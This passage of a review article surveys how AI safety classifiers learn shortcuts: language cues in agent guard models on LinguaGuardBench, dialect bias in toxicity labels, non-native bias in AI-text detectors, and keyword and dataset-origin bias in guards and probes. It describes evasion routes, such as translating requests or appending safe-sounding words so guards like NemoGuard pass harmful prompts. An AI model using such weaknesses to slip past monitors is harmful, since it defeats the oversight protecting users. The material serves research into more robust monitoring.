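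If harm and language features share directions, removing one should affect the other. Upadhyaya and Sikdar set the five harm features for Hindi to zero for the first 100 tokens of each model's answers. All three models gave fewer harmful answers. Llama and Qwen, where the overlap at the chosen layer was above 0.5, also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi. Gemma, with an overlap of 0.04, kept answering in Hindi.

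Another experiment removed Vietnamese features for harmless answers and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. The share of Qwen's output in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points, while Llama's hardly changed. The cosine similarity between the Vietnamese and Chinese safety features was 0.81 in Qwen and 0.03 in Llama.

These interventions are good evidence that safety and language are entangled in some models, although each covered only one or two languages. They are weaker evidence about classifiers, because the harm features predicted whether the model's own answer would be harmful, not whether the user's request was.

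The study suggests a tradeoff in choosing a layer for a probe. Information about harm was strongest in late layers, but in Llama and Gemma the languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers. The LessWrong study also found that language was a weaker competing signal in those layers. A probe in a late layer might therefore have a clearer safety signal but a greater risk of relying on language.

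### LinguaGuardBench

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) directly tested guard models, the classifiers that monitor AI agents. These agents carry out tasks through tool calls, such as reading an email or making a payment. Before each call, the guard reads the user's request, the record of the agent's actions so far and the proposed call, then decides whether to block it. One danger is that an attacker has planted instructions in a web page or email the agent has read.

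Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, has 1,220 steps (868 safe and 352 unsafe) from 589 agent runs. The runs use 58 different user instructions. The researchers translated only those instructions, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the rest of each step byte-for-byte identical. The correct verdict is the same in every version because the proposed action doesn't change.

A guard may also change its verdict for trivial reasons. To measure this, the researchers made a placebo version of each instruction by adding a space at the end and reducing double spaces to single ones. They then subtracted its effect:

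placebo-adjusted flip rate = flip rate after translation − flip rate after the whitespace change

GLM 5.2 changed 6.5% of its verdicts when the request was in Turkish, but it also changed 6.1% after the whitespace edit, so translation added only 0.4 points. ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, changed 12.1% in Swahili and 1.6% after the whitespace edit, a difference of 10.5 points.

The team ran 19 guards, though not all of them in every language. The table gives average placebo-adjusted flip rates, in percentage points, for guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, except one very small model that barely worked as a guard in English.

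| Guards | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Five general models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four built for agents | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |

All nine guards changed more verdicts in Amharic than in French, so the increase doesn't come from one outlier. But the average does depend on a few models. For example, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B contributes about half of the Amharic figure for the five general models.

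Rewording the instructions in English had less effect than translation. The six rewordings included typos, a human paraphrase and several styles written by a language model. Averaged over all six, the flip rate of every general model was at most 1.4 points above the placebo. ShieldAgent was more sensitive, with an increase of 3.5 points for rewording, compared with 7.7 for translation.

#### Over-blocking and missed attacks

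Flip rates don't show whether the guards became stricter or more lenient, so the next table gives the percentage-point change from English in the share of safe steps blocked and the share of unsafe steps caught.

| Guard | Safe steps blocked, Turkish | Safe steps blocked, Amharic | Unsafe steps caught, Turkish | Unsafe steps caught, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | no change | no change | no change | no change |
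| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.5 | not tested | −0.4 | not tested |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +4.1 | +5.0 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | +2.0 | +2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −0.6 | −1.4 | −4.3 | −7.4 |
| Safiron 8B | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −3.1 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | +2.8 | +1.8 | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | −3.8 | −3.8 | −1.4 | +1.7 |

Under translation, open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more safe steps. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had a statistically significant fall in the share of attacks caught. Size is only a rough guide, since TS-Guard is small but also blocked more safe steps in three languages. ShieldAgent wrongly blocked 44% of safe steps in English and fewer in all five other languages, with no significant loss of attacks caught.

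The most capable models' error rates hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had no significant shift in either kind of error, and GLM 5.2 had only one, a 1.1-point fall in false positives in French. Gemini's stability doesn't show how well it reads Amharic, because removing the user's request altogether left its verdict unchanged in all 3,660 comparisons. It could decide from the record of the agent's actions alone. This protects Gemini from changes of language on this benchmark, but a guard that ignores the request would do badly when only the request shows whether an action is allowed.

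Much of the effect on weaker guards came from a few instructions. With one Turkish request for a hotel recommendation in Paris, TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of 26 steps to blocking 92%. That instruction accounts for about 21 of the guard's 113 changed verdicts in Turkish. Long lists of tasks also caused large changes in several guards. The researchers calculated their margins of error as if the 589 runs were independent, but the runs share only 58 instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that the margins are probably too narrow.

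#### A language cue or poor reading

The increase from French to Amharic may reflect poor reading, because models have seen much less Amharic. It may also arise because Amharic is a more distinctive cue, being rarer and the only language in the test with a non-Latin script. The errors of individual guards are more informative.

Nemotron 3.5 blocked safe steps 4.7 points more often in German and 5.0 points more often in Amharic. The rate barely rose in French and fell slightly in Swahili. The model is almost certainly better at German than Swahili, so weak comprehension is a poor explanation for its errors. A general tendency to block foreign languages doesn't fit the French and Swahili results either. The model may have learned something specific to certain languages, or to certain instructions in those languages.

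The Gemma models' results are also consistent with a language cue. These models caught every attack in English, so a general shift towards blocking could appear only as extra false positives, which it did in Turkish and Amharic. Nemotron Nano 9B's results are harder to interpret. It caught fewer attacks in all five languages than in English and blocked slightly fewer safe steps. This could reflect poor comprehension of the requests or a general shift towards allowing steps when the request isn't in English.

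Demirkiran and Ernstberger also checked whether the agent's record repeated the user's request in English, which it did in about 60% of steps. They expected guards to change more verdicts when the record didn't repeat the request, because the guard would then depend on the translation. This was true of most of the guards that over-blocked. Nemotron 3.5's adjusted flip rate was 2.8 points without the English request in the record and 1.8 with it. Nemotron Nano 9B showed the reverse, at 1.2 points without it and 2.2 with it. The researchers suggest that some guards treat a foreign-language request as suspicious, while others respond to the mismatch between a translated request and an English record.

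They did this analysis after seeing the results, so its conclusion is a hypothesis that still needs testing. The experiment also created part of the mismatch. In real use, an agent with a Turkish user might write some of its notes in Turkish, which would reduce the mismatch in the guard's input.

The researchers read the German and Turkish versions themselves, so mistranslation probably explains little of the effect in those languages. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so the researchers used two language models to check those versions. Four of the 58 Amharic instructions needed corrections, including one in which "both lunch and dinner" had become "lunch or dinner".

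The study tested only Gemini with the request removed. Running this control on small guards could help separate the remaining explanations. A guard that can't read Amharic should give similar verdicts with an Amharic request and with no request, while one that uses the language as a cue should give different verdicts. For now, the over-blocking is reasonable evidence that some mid-sized guards use language as a cue, but the cause of the missed attacks in small guards is still unknown.

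### Whether rare languages are always less safe

Researchers have often found that chat models give more harmful answers in languages with little training data. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested how general this is on 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. They sent each configuration MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, collecting 1.9 million responses. The study measured whether models refused or otherwise answered safely, so we can't infer from it how a guard model would classify the same requests.

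The researchers analysed the responses with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the models are the students. The probability that model j answers prompt i safely in language L is

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

where σ is the logistic function. θ is the model's general safety and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language for all prompts, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

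If α is 1 and θ exceeds β by 3, the model answers safely 95% of the time in English. If τ is 1 for a translation and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 88%. Counting harmful answers would show the fall, but not whether the model, the language or that one prompt caused it.

Some models gave more harmful answers in rare languages, but others did not. GPT models often gave the most harmful answers in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English answers and 12.3% of Bengali answers were harmful.

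The count of 22 overstates the independent evidence, because the 61 configurations came from only 16 models, mostly tested at several temperatures. On a second benchmark, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. Eight of these were Grok configurations, down from 16 on MultiJail, and eight were now GPT configurations. The reversal therefore occurs outside MultiJail too, though which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

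Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in rare languages only because it hadn't understood the requests. A language model classified 2.2% of Grok's responses as failures to understand, and correcting for them changed the rates of harmful answers by less than one percentage point. Poor comprehension therefore explains little of Grok's reversal.

A language cue could still explain some of the MultiJail results. The dataset has no matched harmless requests, so, as with altered letters, a model that refuses more requests of every kind in Bengali would look safer in that language. Some of the supposedly harmful prompts are also harmless. A language model rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card.

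Mistranslation affected some prompts but explained little of the overall pattern. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and judged 40 poor or unintelligible. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ across the dataset. However, six severe mistranslations appeared among the prompts with the most extreme values, including the one about hot-wiring a car.

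A faithful translation can also lose some of the original's force. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 referred to American institutions or racial slurs, and others seemed less threatening or less specific in the second language. If a prompt is less threatening to its readers, a different response may be reasonable even though the translation is accurate.

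The rare languages Javanese and Swahili had the most prompts that were harder than in English. After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, these made up 44% of the tested prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models also answered less consistently in rare languages when given the same prompt repeatedly. A model can therefore look safer on average in a rare language and still fail on prompts it handles well in English.

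### Dialect and toxicity labels

The training labels for text in dialect may themselves be wrong. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes the main early findings. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found a similar bias in all five.

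Sap and colleagues also showed in an experiment that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. The wording was the same, so part of the problem lay in how people read the tweets. In later work (2022), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

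Biased labels are hard to detect with an ordinary test. Suppose annotators mark 20% of harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, but only 10% of other harmless tweets. A classifier that reproduced their judgements exactly would score 100% on a test set labelled by the same annotators, yet it would wrongly flag harmless tweets in the dialect at twice the rate of other harmless tweets. In the example of Spanish code and English prose, however, every label was correct, and the problem was that the data lacked the other combinations.

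More recent studies still find a gap. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, and found that it gave text in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as text in Standard American English. For "identity hate", the ratio was 8.8. These are ratios of scores, so they don't measure how many more posts a platform would remove. A large ratio may have little effect if nearly all the scores are well below the threshold for removal, but even a small difference can affect many posts when their scores are close to it.

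Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a related bias in reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. Their paper, *Rejected Dialects*, compared paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, some machine-translated and some written by people. The reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the African American Language texts, and often scored them lower than their mainstream counterparts. The models also favoured replies in mainstream English when the user had written in African American Language. Because the texts were paired, the gap is less likely to come from differences in topic.

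The early result has held up in a later test of a toxicity classifier, and a similar bias exists in some models used to train chatbots. Neither of the 2025 studies measured how often current guard models block harmless requests in African American English, so the size of the problem there is uncertain.

### Non-native English and AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors classify a text by its origin, so style is legitimate evidence for them, but they make mistakes when a style common in AI writing is also common in a particular group of people. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but only 5.2% of the American ones.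 All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

The proposed cause was perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

Fluent AI text tends to have low perplexity because language models generate words to which they assign high probability. People with a limited English vocabulary may also choose common, predictable words. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

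Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more native, and the average false-positive rate fell to 11.8%. This is persuasive because ChatGPT's involvement should, if anything, have made the essays more likely to be flagged. They also had ChatGPT simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. That result is weaker evidence because the detectors could have been responding to ChatGPT's rewriting.

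The study was small, and its two groups differed in age and in the kind of essay they had written. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin responded that its own detector's false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words.

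#### Later tests

In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) repeated the comparison in Czech and found no systematic bias in three kinds of detector. Non-native writers' essays were harder to predict than those of native-speaking schoolchildren. Limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but grammatical errors make it less so. The researchers think errors matter more in Czech because its word endings are more complex.

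Non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces, made one of their detectors appear to favour native speakers. It correctly classified 71.6% of the schoolchildren's essays, compared with 52.4% of the non-native ones, but the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, accuracy on the schoolchildren's essays fell to 42.4%. The detector had apparently learned to associate rare characters with human authors, although non-breaking spaces didn't occur in its training data.

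Al Ali and colleagues also ran a commercial detector, Plagramme, on the English essays from 2023. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is much better than the earlier average of 61.2% for TOEFL essays, but a gap remains between the two groups. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so something else must explain the remaining errors. These results could overstate progress, because the essays have been public since 2023 and developers may have used them to improve their products.

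Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided comparing different groups of writers. They took 135,389 documents by non-native speakers and compared each one before and after a professional editor had revised it. For documents from before ChatGPT, the 13 open detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Those figures depend heavily on the study's single threshold of 0.5 for every detector, which suits some of them badly. The effect of editing is more informative:

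| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |

A second set of figures in the study differs by up to four points for these detectors but shows changes in the same direction. The same edits made some detectors more likely to flag a document and others less likely, so more native-sounding English is not always less likely to be flagged. Since the author and content stayed the same, this supports the view that detectors respond to style. The study included no commercial detectors, and one of its authors works for the company that edited the documents.

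In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran the commercial detector GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and the researchers found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. AI-text detectors can therefore avoid the bias that Liang and colleagues found, although Plagramme's results show that it can persist in newer detectors.

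In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The near absence of flags in the older essays suggests that most of this gap reflects greater use of AI by international applicants rather than bias. However, the applicants to a competitive programme probably wrote better English than many non-native students. Isley and colleagues counted an essay as flagged only when GPTZero gave high confidence that AI had written most of it, so a school that acts on lower-confidence results could wrongly accuse more people.

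## Keywords, phrasing and dataset origin

A classifier can also learn surface features from ordinary, correctly spelled English. The harmful prompts in a training set may share certain words, take the form of commands, or come from a different collection than the harmless ones. These cues are harder to spot than Base64 or Cyrillic letters because each text looks normal on its own and the pattern appears only across thousands of examples.

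### Scoring words by their association with a label

One way to find suspicious words is to calculate p(l | w), the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label. But rare words dominate such a ranking, since a word that occurs only once always has a share of 100% for some label. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, used local mutual information (LMI) instead, which also takes account of how often the word and the label occur together:

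LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) / p(l))

The logarithm is zero when the word tells us nothing about the label, and positive when the word makes the label more likely.

Suppose a training set contains 100,000 words, half of them in safe prompts. The table gives invented counts for three words, with natural logarithms.

| Word | Occurrences | In safe prompts | Share | LMI with "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
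| "how" | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0.00529 |
| "sourdough" | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.00003 |
| "the" | 6,000 | 3,060 | 51% | 0.00061 |

The score for "how" is 0.009 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.00529, about 150 times the score for "sourdough". This makes sense because a classifier gains very little from a word that occurs five times. But "the" also scores far above "sourdough", although it is almost evenly split between the labels. A list of top LMI words can therefore mix strong cues with words that are just very common.

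Schuster and colleagues applied the score to pairs of words in FEVER, a dataset of claims for systems to check against evidence. The pair most associated with refuted claims was "did not", and 83% of its occurrences were in such claims. Most of the others in the top ten were also negations, such as "failed to", because annotators had often made false claims by negating true ones. "To be" was also in the top ten, although only 50% of its occurrences were in refuted claims. As with the earlier statistical definitions, a high score doesn't show that a correlation is spurious.

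### Keyword bias in guard models

In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) calculated LMI scores for the training data of WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter guard model. The five items most associated with safe prompts were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". Much of the data is synthetic, and its safe prompts tend to be questions, while harmful ones tend to be commands starting with words like "Write" or "Create".

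To see whether guards use these words, the team made meaningless prompts, such as "controversial target from against:", by randomly drawing between 1 and 100 of the words most associated with harm. WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard generally rejected more of these prompts as the number of words grew. As with the one-word inputs in the SNLI experiment, the result may not carry over to real sentences.

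In a second experiment, the researchers left the harmful requests intact and appended safe-associated words to 683 prompts. NemoGuard wrongly accepted 135 of these prompts, and WildGuard accepted 20. Their recall on the same benchmark suggests that they would have missed about 40 and 5, respectively, without the extra words. A few safe-sounding words at the end of a request can therefore change the verdict, although WildGuard still caught 97% of the prompts.

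The team also compared WildGuard's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) on each benchmark with the words in that benchmark's safe prompts. In the safe training prompts, 33% of words were safe-associated and 17% were harm-associated.

| Benchmark | Safe-associated words in safe prompts | Harm-associated words in safe prompts | WildGuard's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 29% | 13% | 98% |
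| WildGuardTest | 18% | 28% | 93% |
| JailbreakBench | 4% | 31% | 69% |
| OR-Bench | 15% | 30% | 40% |

Precision was highest on XSTest, where the safe prompts most resemble the training data. Keywords can't fully explain the differences in precision, because it was much lower on OR-Bench than on WildGuardTest even though their safe prompts used similar words. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains. WildGuard must have used something besides keywords, because it caught 91.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts even though they contain more safe-associated words (36%) than harm-associated ones (14%).

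Finally, the researchers tried to remove the shortcut from WildGuard's verdicts. Shuffling a prompt's words destroys most of its meaning but keeps its keywords, so they treated the guard's score on the shuffled prompt as the keywords' contribution and subtracted some or all of it from the original score. Full subtraction for harm-associated words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) from 93.6% to 86.3%. For safe-associated words, it raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. The best F1 in any setting was 80.8%, up from 79.6% for the original guard.

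Tasawong and colleagues conclude that developers must get the guard to use the intended features as well as suppress shortcuts. Keywords often indicate the right verdict, so subtracting their influence also loses the correct verdicts that depended on them, and it doesn't improve how the guard interprets the request. Moving the threshold also reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, so the small gain in F1 is weak evidence of better judgement.

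### Baselines that see only part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that receives only part of each example, where that part shouldn't be enough to determine the label. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier, trained on hypotheses without premises, is one example. Schuster and colleagues built one for fact-checking by giving BERT only the claims, without the evidence. It scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the same label.

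Some of that success might come from general knowledge, since a system that has learned relevant facts can classify a claim correctly without the evidence. To test this, the team trained a simpler classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so general knowledge apparently explained little of the success.

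A strong partial-input baseline shows that a dataset contains cues, but not that a classifier with the full input relies on them. Schuster and colleagues tested this by writing a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each original pair. For example, they matched a claim and evidence that Tim Roth is an English actor with an invented claim and evidence that he is American. Combining the two claims with the two pieces of evidence gives four pairs, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once, so the claim alone doesn't help predict the label. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the original two-label data to 58.3% on the new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the invented evidence contradicts well-known facts, which may also have confused BERT, but the drop is large.

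In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) got a more favourable result for natural language inference. Their RoBERTa model, trained on the SNLI dataset, reached 70% accuracy with the hypothesis alone and 91% with the premise as well. Srikanth and Rudinger took 300 test examples that a crude classifier had labelled correctly and edited each premise to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and get nearly all of these wrong. RoBERTa got about 73% right on average, but only 42% where the label changed from neutral to entailment. They therefore call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but not that it is.

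These two results are compatible because they involve different models and datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), a later study with more tasks, found that reliance on partial inputs varies with the task and the data.

A weak baseline is a good sign, but it rules out only the cues in its input. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), another fact-checking dataset, a claim-only classifier scored 58%, just above the 56% for guessing the most common label. The dataset still had a weak correlation between supported claims and evidence that came first on its page, which no claim-only classifier could detect. *AmbiFC* (2021) took its claims from questions people had asked, instead of having workers alter existing claims, and its claim-only classifier beat guessing by less than two points.

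In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) removed everything from the text except stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and classifiers could still predict the label significantly better than chance. The stop words weren't necessary for good accuracy on familiar data, but they could make a classifier worse on unfamiliar data.

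### Probes compared with word counts

A useful baseline for detecting harmful prompts is a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases but otherwise ignores word order. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared probes with one such classifier, naive Bayes. They trained each probe on one malicious dataset and one benign one, such as AdvBench (harmful instructions) and Alpaca (ordinary chatbot instructions). Probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models scored above 98% on other prompts from the same two datasets. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%.

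Equal accuracy doesn't show that two classifiers rely on the same features. If one dataset is about crimes and the other about recipes, a system that understands every sentence and one that counts words will both score nearly 100%. The comparison is a stronger criticism of the test than of the probes, because it shows that a high score on such data isn't evidence of understanding. Probes on the models' first layer, which has done little processing, also scored 94% to 98%.

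The probes did far worse on new datasets. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with Alpaca as the benign training data. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious prompts, so accuracy on them is the share of malicious prompts caught. Dolly contains only benign prompts.

| Malicious training data | Same datasets | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 86.0% |
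| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 94.2% |

A probe on the larger Gemma-3-27B caught none of the HarmBench prompts. The probe may have learned the wrong feature, or it may still rank harmful prompts above ordinary ones but give both lower scores than before, so that its threshold is now too high.

Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these benign "cleaned" prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts, accuracy recovered, rising from about 21% to at least 96% for Llama. The probes had apparently learned to associate a particular phrasing of instructions with malice.

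GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded like the original words, which produced odd phrases such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Rephrasing may have removed that oddness along with the phrasing, so the cause isn't certain. The rephrased prompts were also all harmless, so a probe that classifies any unfamiliar phrasing as benign would score well on them.

The probes also responded to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The language models themselves did much better when the researchers asked them to classify prompts, with 96.5% to 100% accuracy on four of the original datasets. Word counts can also nearly separate those datasets, but the models had no training examples from which to learn the datasets' quirks. The models probably contained the information needed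 for more accurate classification, but the training data did not require the probes to use it.

#### Prompts whose words don't give the label away

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, as in questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on prompt types absent from its training data and compared it with text-only classifiers, the best of which used counts of short character sequences. Tsatsos then tested the XSTest-trained classifiers on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and benign ones that sound harmful.

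| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmful-sounding but benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported |

On XSTest, the probes beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, so they used information beyond the wording. On OR-Bench, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, which suggests that much of what they detect is whether a prompt sounds harmful. However, OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, and some of its "benign" prompts may be borderline.

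The training data explains part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues. Their probes learned from datasets in which alarming words almost always indicated harm, whereas XSTest includes many harmless examples that contain such words. Similarly, in the LessWrong study, a third kind of text usually moved a classifier toward the intended feature.

Tsatsos's results also show how much the choice of threshold can matter. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Yet the same probes ranked those toxic prompts above ordinary Alpaca instructions with an AUC of at least 0.944. The choice of threshold may therefore explain some of the collapse that Wang and colleagues found, but it wouldn't explain why their probes flagged questions about bread.

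The study mainly tested whether developers can reuse a probe after training the underlying model further. When Tsatsos moved the probes to eight later versions of the four models, their AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027, so a probe's strengths and faults may both carry over.

Dedicated products can have a similar weakness. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found that three released detectors for planted instructions responded more to harmful-sounding content than to the structure of the attack, and that their confidence scores were almost at the maximum when they missed an attack.

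### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

The origin of a text can itself be a cue. Fomin trained probes for malicious prompts on about 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. With two similar datasets merged, six are entirely malicious, five are entirely benign and six are mixed. Any feature that identifies one of the 11 single-label datasets, such as the layout of a company email, also reveals the label.

Ordinary cross-validation can't reveal this, because it divides every dataset between the training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing, which keeps each dataset in turn out of training, removes this advantage. The drop in AUC reported earlier was for Llama-3.1-8B, and three other models had similar or larger ones:

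| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The probe's detection rate varied widely between datasets, which an average does not show. With Llama, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, though both consist of harmful requests. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of an AI agent's tools, it caught 98.9% with Llama and none with the smallest Qwen model.

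Fomin trained a classifier to predict a prompt's source dataset from the activations. It was right 96.6% of the time with sparse-autoencoder features and 89.1% with raw activations, compared with about 14% for always naming the largest dataset. The activations therefore contain information about the source dataset that a probe could use, but this doesn't prove that a probe trained to detect attacks uses it.

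The drop in AUC has other possible causes. Mosscap is the only dataset devoted to tricking a chatbot into revealing a password, so leaving it out of training removes nearly all examples of that attack as well as any cue to the dataset's origin. Even a probe that used no shortcuts might then do worse on Mosscap, where accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. Accuracy also fell sharply on some mixed datasets, including from 94.5% to 69.1% on one where half the prompts are malicious. Recognizing that dataset doesn't reveal a prompt's label, but the probe may have learned patterns that predict the label only within it. The leave-one-out AUC also pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, so differences in their scales could account for some of the decline.

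#### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin looked for the features responsible by measuring how much of a feature's weight survives the removal of any one dataset:

rⱼ = minimum over i of (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. If a feature's weight is 0.80 in the full probe, 0.60 without one dataset and 0.02 without another, its retention is 0.02 / 0.80 = 0.025, which means the probe used the feature almost entirely because of the second dataset.

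Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe, 14 had retention below 0.5, and Fomin classed them as shortcuts. The proportion ranges from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Eight of the 14 were active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were much more active on malicious prompts, so a search for associations between features and labels would have wrongly identified them as real signs of an attack.

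However, low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. A feature that recognised attempts to extract a password would probably lose much of its weight without Mosscap, even though it would be a good sign of an attack.

#### Fixes that didn't close the gap

Fomin then tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data, six on Llama and one on Gemma, but none came close to closing the gap.

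| Method | Change in leave-one-dataset-out performance |
|---|---|
| Training against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Giving examples from small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 points |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balancing malicious and benign examples | about zero |
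| Switching off 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 points |

Removing the 16 directions probably failed because they also carry information about attacks. They contained 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, whereas removing these 16 improved accuracy by 21.4 points on a set of email attacks but reduced it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

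Switching off the 14 shortcut features in Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features carried similar information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Leave-one-dataset-out testing is therefore better at showing how much a normal test overstates a classifier's performance than at showing why.

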